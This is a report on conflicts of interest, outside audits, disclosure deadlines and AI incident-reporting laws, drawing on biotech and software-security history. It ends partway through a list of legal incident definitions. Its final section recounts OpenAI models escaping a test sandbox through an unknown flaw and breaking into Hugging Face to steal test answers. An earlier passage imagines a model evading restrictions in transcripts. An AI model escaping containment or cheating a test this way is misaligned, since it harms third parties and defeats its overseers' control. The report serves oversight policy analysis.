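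Declaring a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes, and some advisers stood to gain if people picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people picked it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser declared it. People trusted the advice less after a declaration, but they didn't want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. They resisted better if they could decide in private or think it over first, or if they learned about the conflict from someone else.

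A company scientist who writes for the public differs from these advisers because readers can ignore a paper without offending its author, and other scientists can check it. The experiments are a better guide to private briefings, where a minister meets a lab's chief scientist and has nobody else in the room to ask. An official in that position should get the scientist's declaration from a third party before the meeting and wait until afterwards to decide.

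### What a good discount looks like

The American doctors may have been right to mark down rigorous company trials. The Cochrane review found that company-funded studies favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did, even though the usual signs of rigour were no worse. It therefore makes sense to trust a company-funded trial a little less than an equally rigorous-looking trial that no company paid for.

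But trusting every company trial less by the same amount doesn't help a doctor find the bad ones. Suppose she reads 100 company-funded trials, of which 70 are sound, and would normally act on all of them. If the declarations make her ignore a third of them at random, she will act on about 47 sound trials and 20 unsound ones. The share that is sound will still be 70%, and she will be ignoring about 23 sound trials.

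Suppose instead that the declarations prompt her to check whether each company registered its trial, used a fair comparison and let outsiders analyse the data. If these checks catch 20 of the 30 unsound trials and wrongly reject 7 of the 70 sound ones, she will rely on 63 sound trials and 10 unsound ones, so 86% of them will be sound. The declarations help only because they lead her to check features that differ between sound and unsound trials.

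An independent second opinion can also help. Robertson found that declarations improved people's estimates when they could also hear from an unbiased adviser, but might make those estimates worse when the adviser with a conflict was giving honest advice. In the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people used a second opinion properly only when they heard both opinions at once, they knew which adviser had a conflict, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

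### Undeclared ties in technology research

In AI, many researchers don't have to declare anything. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Only 2.68% came entirely from companies, so most papers with a company-affiliated author were joint work with academics.

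Anyone can see these ties, because the company's name is on the paper. Bosten and Kleinberg did not count grants, shares or former jobs, and the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare them. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a tick-box to the submission form.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for hidden ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, counting employment, funding and joint papers with company staff within each journal's look-back period.

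They found that 49% of the papers had such ties, but a reader could have spotted them in only 20%, even by checking the affiliations and acknowledgements as well as the formal declaration. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with ties, and none of the papers mentioned this.

Failing to declare a tie wasn't necessarily dishonest, since the most common tie was having written a paper with a company's employee, which many scientists might not regard as a financial interest. The team also counted a Microsoft grant as a tie for a paper about Twitter, reasoning that companies have an interest in research on their competitors. A stricter definition would give a lower figure. But when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which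 a company had funded the editors, so they must have missed many ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors state that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment by any social media company. This is more useful than "no competing interests", because a reader could disprove it if it were false. Their own declaration is unusually detailed and includes Microsoft's support for a research centre that two of them belong to.

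Missing declarations matter more when scientists give political advice. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without the names of the authors or companies.

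Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article's position, so they had a reason to look for faults in it. Anyone who searched for the authors' names would have found the undeclared roles, but an official reading the article would have had to look up 17 people and had no reason to suspect that this was necessary. The failure to declare the roles doesn't make the argument wrong.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

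A declaration of funding can leave out the most important part of the arrangement. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished maths problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time.

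Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that not telling them was a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

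OpenAI's access to the answers matters more here than its funding. A reader who knew about the funding might have trusted the score slightly less, but one who also knew that OpenAI had most of the answers would have asked whether the model had seen them. Epoch AI had held back a set of problems to check for cheating. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems the company has seen. If it also solves about 25% of the hidden ones, the company's access probably didn't matter, but if it solves only 5%, something is wrong.

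Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had announced the score of a different version, which had used more computing power, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. The result therefore doesn't prove cheating, but it shows why a declaration should come with details of how the company ran the test.

Epoch AI would have had to break its contract to follow a strict declaration rule. Research groups should therefore refuse any contract that stops them from saying who funds a test and who can see the answers. Journals and conferences could reject papers that depend on such a contract.

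### Employees who own shares

An AI researcher who comments on risk online usually has no editor who asks for a declaration. Readers can often find out where the researcher works, but not what he or she owns. Knowing the current employer may not be enough to identify the researcher's financial interests. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic without equity in the company but still had equity in OpenAI.

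A useful declaration from an employee might read: "I work for this lab and own shares in it worth about three years' salary. I also own shares in a competitor, where I used to work. My employer did not see this post before I published it." Stating the holding in years of salary lets readers judge how much it matters to the speaker without revealing an exact sum. The declaration should also include options and shares that employees will receive only by staying, because these give them a reason not to upset the company.

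A declaration of financial interests won't help readers decide which of two employees of the same lab to believe if both own similar stakes in it. Readers would learn more by asking each employee which test result would change their mind, and whether anyone outside the company has seen that result.

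## Giving regulators and outside scientists access to the evidence

People who can see a company's evidence depend much less on the speaker's honesty, but somebody has to decide who gets access. In biotechnology, biologists assessed the dangers of their own work at an invitation-only meeting in 1975, while in 1994 a company let critics argue over its safety data at a public meeting.

### Asilomar

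In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to warn him that the combined DNA might multiply in human gut bacteria. Three years later Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until they understood the dangers better.

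About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991) describes the meeting from records and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning*. He became director of the NIH later in 1975, so he had to defend the rules that followed. Berg had the final say on whom to invite. At least four of the scientists worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

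The organisers spent the last night writing a statement, which the participants approved by a show of hands, with only four or five voting against. One of them, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, objected that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. The statement let most experiments resume, with precautions matched to their apparent risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside them. The day after the vote, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

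### Who was missing

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting considered inviting Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, and they left him out, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Signer's branch of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

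Lawyers spoke on the third day and warned the scientists that the public would insist on a say. But no one represented laboratory workers or nearby residents, and a French participant thought ecologists should have been there.

Critics think this mattered because the people who stood to gain from the research decided which of its risks counted. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's main legacy was a model of scientific self-regulation that may win public acquiescence while protecting scientists' independence.

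A wider invitation list might not have made the safety rules stricter, because the biologists lacked some relevant expertise and may have overestimated the danger as a result. When Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of one panel whether they had ever handled germs that could cause one, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978.

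Outsiders would have been more likely to ask about money. In November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on gene cloning on behalf of Cohen and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Both men had signed the call for a pause. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Few of the participants had heard of it. Cohen said he would not profit personally, but the scientists setting limits on the technique should have been told that the universities of two of its inventors might soon charge for its use.

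### Rules without inspectors

In June 1976 the NIH held a public hearing on permanent guidelines. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who had attended the Asilomar conference, said that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules and suggested consulting people outside science. The NIH heard many objections, then published guidelines much like those the experts had recommended. Its advisory committee continued to meet, generally in public, for a total of 42 meetings by February 1990.

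Open meetings let outsiders argue about the rules but not check whether laboratories followed them. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid (a small loop of DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for about a month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The university investigated the breach only after rumours spread.

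Companies without federal grants did not have to follow the guidelines. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. The company built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying natural DNA, partly because the guidelines did not restrict artificial genes. This was lawful and probably safer, since the scientists knew exactly what they were putting into the bacteria.

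Cohen advised another company, Cetus. Walter Gilbert of Harvard joined the scientific board of Biogen in 1978 and later ran the company. When Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in 20 minutes. By the middle of the decade, many academic biologists were starting companies or licensing their discoveries to them, so regulators who wanted independent advice about gene splicing had fewer people to ask.

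Conflicts of interest were still going undeclared in 2016. Krimsky and Schwab (2018), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, found that six of the 20 people who wrote that year's National Academies report on genetically modified crops had financial conflicts that the report did not declare. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, so he was hardly neutral about these crops, but readers of the report should still have been able to find out about the six members' financial ties.

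### A tomato at a public meeting

Calgene, a small company in Davis, California, spent eight years and $20 million on a tomato that stayed firm while it ripened on the vine. Its scientists inserted a reversed copy of a tomato gene to block an enzyme that softens the fruit. They also added a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin so they could pick out the cells that had taken up the new DNA.

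Roger Salquist, who ran Calgene, says in Retro Report's *Seeing Red* that the company did not have to ask the FDA to approve its Flavr Savr tomato. He asked for a review because he thought the public wouldn't accept the tomato without one. The company made its request in August 1991, and the FDA invited public comments the following May. Calgene separately sought formal approval for the protein that the resistance gene produces, according to the FDA's *Calgene, Inc.; Availability of Letter Concluding Consultation* (1994).

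FDA scientists reviewed Calgene's data but relied on the company's experiments, much as regulators relied on manufacturers' studies of glyphosate. From 6 to 8 April 1994, Calgene's scientists and the FDA's reviewers presented their work in public to the agency's Food Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. BioWorld reported beforehand that the committee had no formal role in the decision, though a serious objection could affect it.

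Most of the committee thought the tomato was safe. Five people from consumer and environmental groups testified, and much of their criticism concerned the FDA's policy, which let each company decide whether its product was similar enough to ordinary food to skip formal approval. They wanted labels on all modified foods and a rule that companies must tell the FDA before selling one. According to BioWorld, activists and at least two panel members accepted that Calgene had been strict with itself but feared that other companies would be less careful.

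The meeting therefore narrowed the dispute. Once critics had seen the data, most had few objections to this tomato and were more concerned about the next product. The FDA also helped to narrow the dispute, as its commissioner, David Kessler, repeatedly steered the panel back to scientific questions. One panel member, Joan Gussow of Columbia University, said she was "deeply troubled by the narrowness of our discussion". FDA's *Biotechnology of Food* (1994) omits her complaint and reports simply that the panel agreed with the agency.

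In May 1994, the FDA told Calgene that its tomato was not significantly different from other tomatoes, and published a summary that responded to public comments.

Makers of later crops used the voluntary consultations the FDA introduced in 1992. A company chooses its tests, discusses the results with the agency and receives a letter, usually without a public meeting. Outsiders can read the letter but can't question the company's scientists before the crop goes on sale. They have to trust the company's choice of tests and the FDA's reading of the results.

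### Did openness win the public's trust?

American shoppers liked the tomato. Salquist says shops sold every one Calgene could supply, for at least twice the normal price. Belinda Martineau, a former Calgene scientist, thinks this was largely because the company had been so open. It labelled the tomatoes, and shops had leaflets explaining how it had modified them.

She may be right, but people may also have wanted a tomato that tasted better in winter, and small supplies sell out easily. The product's later failure is also weak evidence of distrust. Calgene's geneticists knew little about farming and once had to shovel crushed fruit out of a lorry. In *Mistakes Shorten First Approved GMO's Shelf Life*, Philippidis also blames flaws in the company's science and business plan.

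Monsanto bought Calgene and dropped the tomato. By 2012 modified varieties made up 93% of American soybeans and 88% of maize, and much of the crop went into processed food that wasn't labeled as modified. Most Americans were eating these crops by then, but many didn't know it, so we can infer little from this about whether they trusted them.

The British case makes it harder to credit openness for strong sales. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled paste made from genetically modified tomatoes. It sold well until the autumn of 1998, when sales fell sharply. The label hadn't changed, so something else must have caused the fall.

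Several events may help explain why Europe turned against modified food. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance about beef, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Later that year, modified soya began to arrive from America without labels. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists believes this refusal to label was one reason for Europe's opposition. In August 1998, a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, a finding the Royal Society later judged to be flawed. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (Bruening and Lyons, 2000) concludes that objections with little or no scientific merit can influence whether a modified food succeeds.

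The potato story fits the timing best, since the paste had sold well for two years after the news about beef. But the story might have had much less effect on people who still believed what officials told them about food. Because all this happened in one country within three years, nobody can separate the effect of labels or open data from the rest. The best argument for the 1994 meeting is that it gave outsiders a chance to find mistakes, whether or not it made anyone trust Calgene.

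### How to design an outside audit

In an outside audit, another body with access to a company's internal evidence checks the company's safety claims. The audit's designers must make at least four choices, and every option can fail.

| | Option that suits the company | How it fails | Stricter option | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | It picks a lenient one | A regulator | Officials may favour the industry or not know who is competent |
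| Who pays? | The company, directly | The auditor fears losing a client | All companies, through a levy, or the taxpayer | The budget may be too small to attract experts |
| What may the auditor see? | What the company hands over | The worst evidence stays hidden | Anything it asks for | Secrets may leak, and staff may write less down |
| May it publish? | Only with permission | Bad findings disappear | Yes, without permission | It may reveal details that help criminals |

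Meeting only one or two of these conditions is not enough. The 1925 study of leaded petrol had public money and university scientists but still depended on Ethyl's data. The Bureau of Mines was a government body, but Ethyl could veto its papers.

Finding an independent auditor may be just as hard in AI. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an opinion article, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies. A regulator that excluded them all would have few experts left. It could instead accept experts with past ties, disclose those ties, and exclude anyone with a current stake in the company being audited or a competitor.

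An auditor should choose for itself which records to read. Suppose a lab has 10,000 transcripts of its model, and the model evades a restriction in 50 of them. An auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and reading 600 raises this to about 95%. If the company picks the transcripts, the auditor could read 5,000 and find none of the 50.

If a regulator can insist on only one of the stricter options, it should probably choose the auditor's right to publish. An auditor with that right can report that the company selected it, paid it and withheld half the files, and readers can then decide how far to trust the rest of the report. The company could still ask the auditor to remove instructions for a cyberattack or details of an unreleased product. The published version should mark each cut, and a regulator should see the full text.

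An auditor may check whether a model is dangerous or only whether the company followed its own procedures. A company with weak procedures can easily pass the second kind of audit.

### Government testers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before release. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, though it resembles a mandatory Biden administration scheme that Trump revoked in January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving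 the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out.

Britain's AI Security Institute, another government body, also tests models by agreement with the companies. It has published some of its results, and it has generally kept finding ways around safeguards that the companies had thought good enough for release.

Companies don't choose these testers or pay them, which avoids two of the problems in the table. But a company that dislikes the conditions can withdraw, so the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A month may be too short to study a model that can work on a task for a day or more. The governments also have their own interests, since they want AI companies to invest in their countries and want to use the models themselves.

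The European Union relies less on companies' goodwill. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission still has to find enough people who know what to ask for, and the Act does not guarantee that the public will see their findings.

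The Commission has also negotiated access. On 1 June 2026, two months before its new powers were due to begin, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to examine Mythos, a model launched in April that had caused concern in Washington and Brussels.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

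The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
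| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The list of deadlines doesn't specify what the auditors may see, whether they may publish, or when they must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that only the company and its auditor ever read.

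The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to apply. If the auditors only check whether a company meets the standards it wrote for itself, readers will learn little from a clean report about how dangerous its models are. One advantage of hiring early is that a good auditor could object to weak standards while the company is still drafting them.

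To judge the value of these audits, journalists and officials should ask each company for the auditor's contract, or at least the clauses on access, publication and dismissal. They should also ask what other work the auditor does for the company, since an audit firm may be lenient with a client that buys more expensive services from it.

The government may make audits compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding rules. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would require third-party audits, according to EY (2026). A legal requirement would stop companies from opting out, but they could still choose lenient auditors unless the law prevented it.

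### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much AI companies tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator a company satisfied. The indicators cover how a company built its main model (including the data and computing power), what the model can do, what risks it poses, and how people use it after release.

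Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers 13 companies. Seven, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this on its first page and states that the team had already settled the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his work.

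The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies. IBM scored highest with 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that Midjourney and xAI disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that also sell to the public, perhaps because business customers can insist on answers before they buy.

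The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its statements are true or its models safe. A company could earn a point for describing a badly designed test and lose one for not disclosing a good one. The scores also go out of date quickly. In the latest index, OpenAI's score was based on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4, and both companies have released much more capable models since.

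It is still useful to an official negotiating with a company, because it shows which disclosures other companies have managed to make. IBM, for instance, lets outside bodies such as auditors examine its training data. A frontier lab that says it has more valuable secrets to protect than IBM should choose its auditor carefully and require a confidentiality agreement covering the data, rather than keep auditors out.

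## Setting deadlines for telling the public about a known flaw

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw has to decide when to tell the public. If the details come out before there is a fix, criminals can use them, but a company that chooses its own date may delay disclosure for years. Computer security experts argued about this for more than a decade, and many settled on a deadline that the company does not control.

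### From secrecy to a deadline

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. A common but rough estimate is that it disabled 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then on the internet. Administrators had no agreed place to call for help, so the US Defense Department paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center. CERT took reports of flaws in confidence and passed them to the software makers. It generally waited for a fix before it warned the public, so a maker that never produced one could keep its flaw secret indefinitely.

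Bugtraq, an email list that Scott Chasin started in 1993, did the opposite. Anyone could post the full details of a flaw there, often with code that exploited it. Makers complained that this helped intruders, and subscribers answered that makers ignored private reports or dismissed the flaws as theoretical. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, adopted the motto "making the theoretical practical since 1992". It released a tool that recovered Windows passwords, so administrators who doubted the group could test it on their own networks.

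Seven members of L0pht testified to a US Senate committee in May 1998, under pseudonyms such as Mudge and Space Rogue. They said they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. The senators had no way to check this claim, so it deserved less belief than what the password tool demonstrated. The antivirus sellers' forecasts had a similar weakness.

In October 2000, CERT adopted a policy of publishing each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not there was a fix. It could move the date in unusual cases, for example if attackers were already using the flaw.

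A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, published an essay calling for an end to "information anarchy". That summer a program called Code Red had infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Culp argued that researchers who published attack code were helping the people who wrote such programs. *Killing the Messenger*, an editorial in the trade magazine eWeek, accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

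Both sides had a point. Microsoft had released a fix a month before Code Red spread, so its silence was not the problem in that case. But Culp wanted researchers to trust the company that sold the flawed software, and without a deadline that company would decide how long the researchers waited.

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. The team gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The team has since changed its rules several times.

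| Year | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The details come out after 90 days, or as soon as the maker releases a fix |
| 2015 | A maker that needs slightly longer can have up to 14 more days |
| 2020 | The details normally stay private for the full 90 days, even if the fix comes sooner |
| 2021 | If the maker releases a fix in time, users get 30 days to install it before the details come out |
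| 2025 | Within about a week of the report, the public learns which maker and product it concerns |

Most of these changes gave makers or users more time. The team hoped the 2020 rule would lead to more thorough fixes, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. The 2021 rule was meant to give businesses time to install fixes, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* explains. Under the 2025 rule, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial, the team instead tells the public sooner that a flaw exists.

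### Coordinated disclosure step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fixed time. On 30 October 2026, for example, Project Zero reported flaws in Apple's software, which appear on its public list of running deadlines, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. Such a report goes through these steps:

1. **Private report.** The finder sends the maker a technical description detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the flaw. Project Zero's reports also state the deadline.
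2. **Acknowledgement.** The maker confirms that it has the report and says whether it accepts that the flaw is real. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT to contact it.
3. **Clock.** The 90 days run from the date of the report, not from the day the maker agrees that there is a problem. Apple's deadline is 28 January 2027.
4. **Extension.** If Apple needs a little longer, it can ask for up to 14 more days.
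5. **Publication.** If Apple releases a fix on 9 December, the details come out 30 days later, on 8 January. If it has no fix by the deadline and no extension, they come out on 28 January.
6. **Credit.** The maker names the finder in its security notice. This costs the maker almost nothing and gives finders a reason to report flaws privately when they could sell them or post them at once.

### Does publication speed up fixes?

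*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known evidence that it does. The researchers combined records of flaws from the early 2000s held by CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Some flaws were public from the start, some became public while the maker was still working on them, and others stayed secret until the fix. The researchers estimated how likely an unfixed flaw was to be fixed at any given moment, and how much publication changed that likelihood.

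Publication made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, a maker with a 5% chance of finishing its fix in any given week will take 20 weeks on average. If publication raises that chance to 12.5%, the average falls to eight weeks. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than companies that kept their code private.

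The data are hard to interpret because the published flaws were not chosen at random. The Shape of Code, a blog, plotted in 2016 how long the flaws in the team's data went unfixed and found no sign that makers fixed the public ones sooner. That may be because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and makers hurried to fix those. The 2010 study accounted for severity, so its estimate is probably more reliable, but severity scores are crude and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

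Project Zero reported in January 2020 that makers had fixed 97.7% of the flaws it sent them within the limits of its policy, which allowed up to 104 days with the 14-day extension. It later reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These are Google's figures about its own policy, but outsiders can check them because the team publishes its reports with dates. The figures don't show how fast makers would have been without a deadline. Makers may also take more trouble over a report from Google than over one from a student.

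### What attackers gain from publication

Attackers also read security notices. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* that attacks became more frequent after a flaw was made public and then declined. Even a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

Later research suggests that attackers often move faster than the people installing fixes. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders fixed them in about nine of the 15 months it covered. It also found that the timing of attack code's release can shift the advantage, which supports Culp's narrower complaint about publishing such code.

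Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers haven't found it, and estimates vary on how often others find the same flaw. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of them within a year. That same year, a team that included the security expert Bruce Schneier put the figure at 15 to 20% for a different set. If the lower estimate is right, waiting a few months for a fix is usually fairly safe, but neither estimate supports waiting for years.

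A deadline gets much of the benefit of immediate publication with less harm, because the threat of publication is enough to make most companies act. If Project Zero reports 1,000 flaws and companies fix 97.7% of them in time, attackers will see the details of only 23 before there is a fix, compared with all 1,000 if Project Zero published every flaw immediately. A deadline does less for people who don't install the fix, like the victims of Code Red.

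### Why software makers became easier to believe

Before finders set deadlines, an outsider who heard nothing about a product could not tell whether it was sound or its maker was hiding a flaw. Once a finder sets a deadline, the maker can keep the flaw quiet only until that date. A company researcher who calls a real flaw harmless may look foolish within three months, when other people can check the claim by running the finder's demonstration.

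Outsiders can also test a company's claim that it has fixed the flaw. Since 2020, Project Zero has responded to incomplete fixes by adding the details to its original report, without setting a new deadline. That report may already be public, so the company has a strong reason to get the fix right the first time.

Project Zero's members are company scientists, and Google may gain when they embarrass its competitors. A reader commenting on *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) made this point, but added that half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's products. The reader thought the team's credibility depended on holding Google to the same deadline. Anyone can check whether the team does this, because the list gives the product's maker and the dates for each flaw.

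All this applies only to flaws that outsiders find and report. When a company's own staff discover a flaw, no outsider is waiting to publish it, so the company can fix it quietly or leave it unfixed. Company staff first discovered most of what the public has learned about dangerous behaviour in unreleased AI models.

### Legal deadlines for AI incidents

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but not all of them apply yet. The table shows the position in December 2026.

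| Rule | In force? | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, the first due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
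| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No guaranteed publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as those used in hiring | No, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, or less for a death or damage to critical infrastructure | No guaranteed publication |

California's deadlines come from the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and New York's come from the amended act published by the New York State Senate. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that New York opened its register of AI developers in November and that a similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

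In the EU, a voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for the most powerful models. Companies that signed it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. For high-risk systems, the EU has postponed incident reporting among other duties, as Pinsent Masons explains. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

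These deadlines are much shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, but they are for reporting to a government. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports. State officials may pass them to the governor and legislators, but those copies may omit anything the company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). A company could therefore report an incident on time without the public ever learning which company it was.

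The deadlines also start differently. In computer security, the deadline runs from the finder's report, and the finder has a copy. SB 53's 15 days run from the date the company discovers the incident, which often nobody outside the company knows. New York's rule is a little stricter, because its 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. In either state, outsiders may learn that the company knew earlier only if an employee reveals it, and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers.

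### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of these laws came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. They used an unknown software flaw to get out of the closed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

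Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could be so. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident:

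- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
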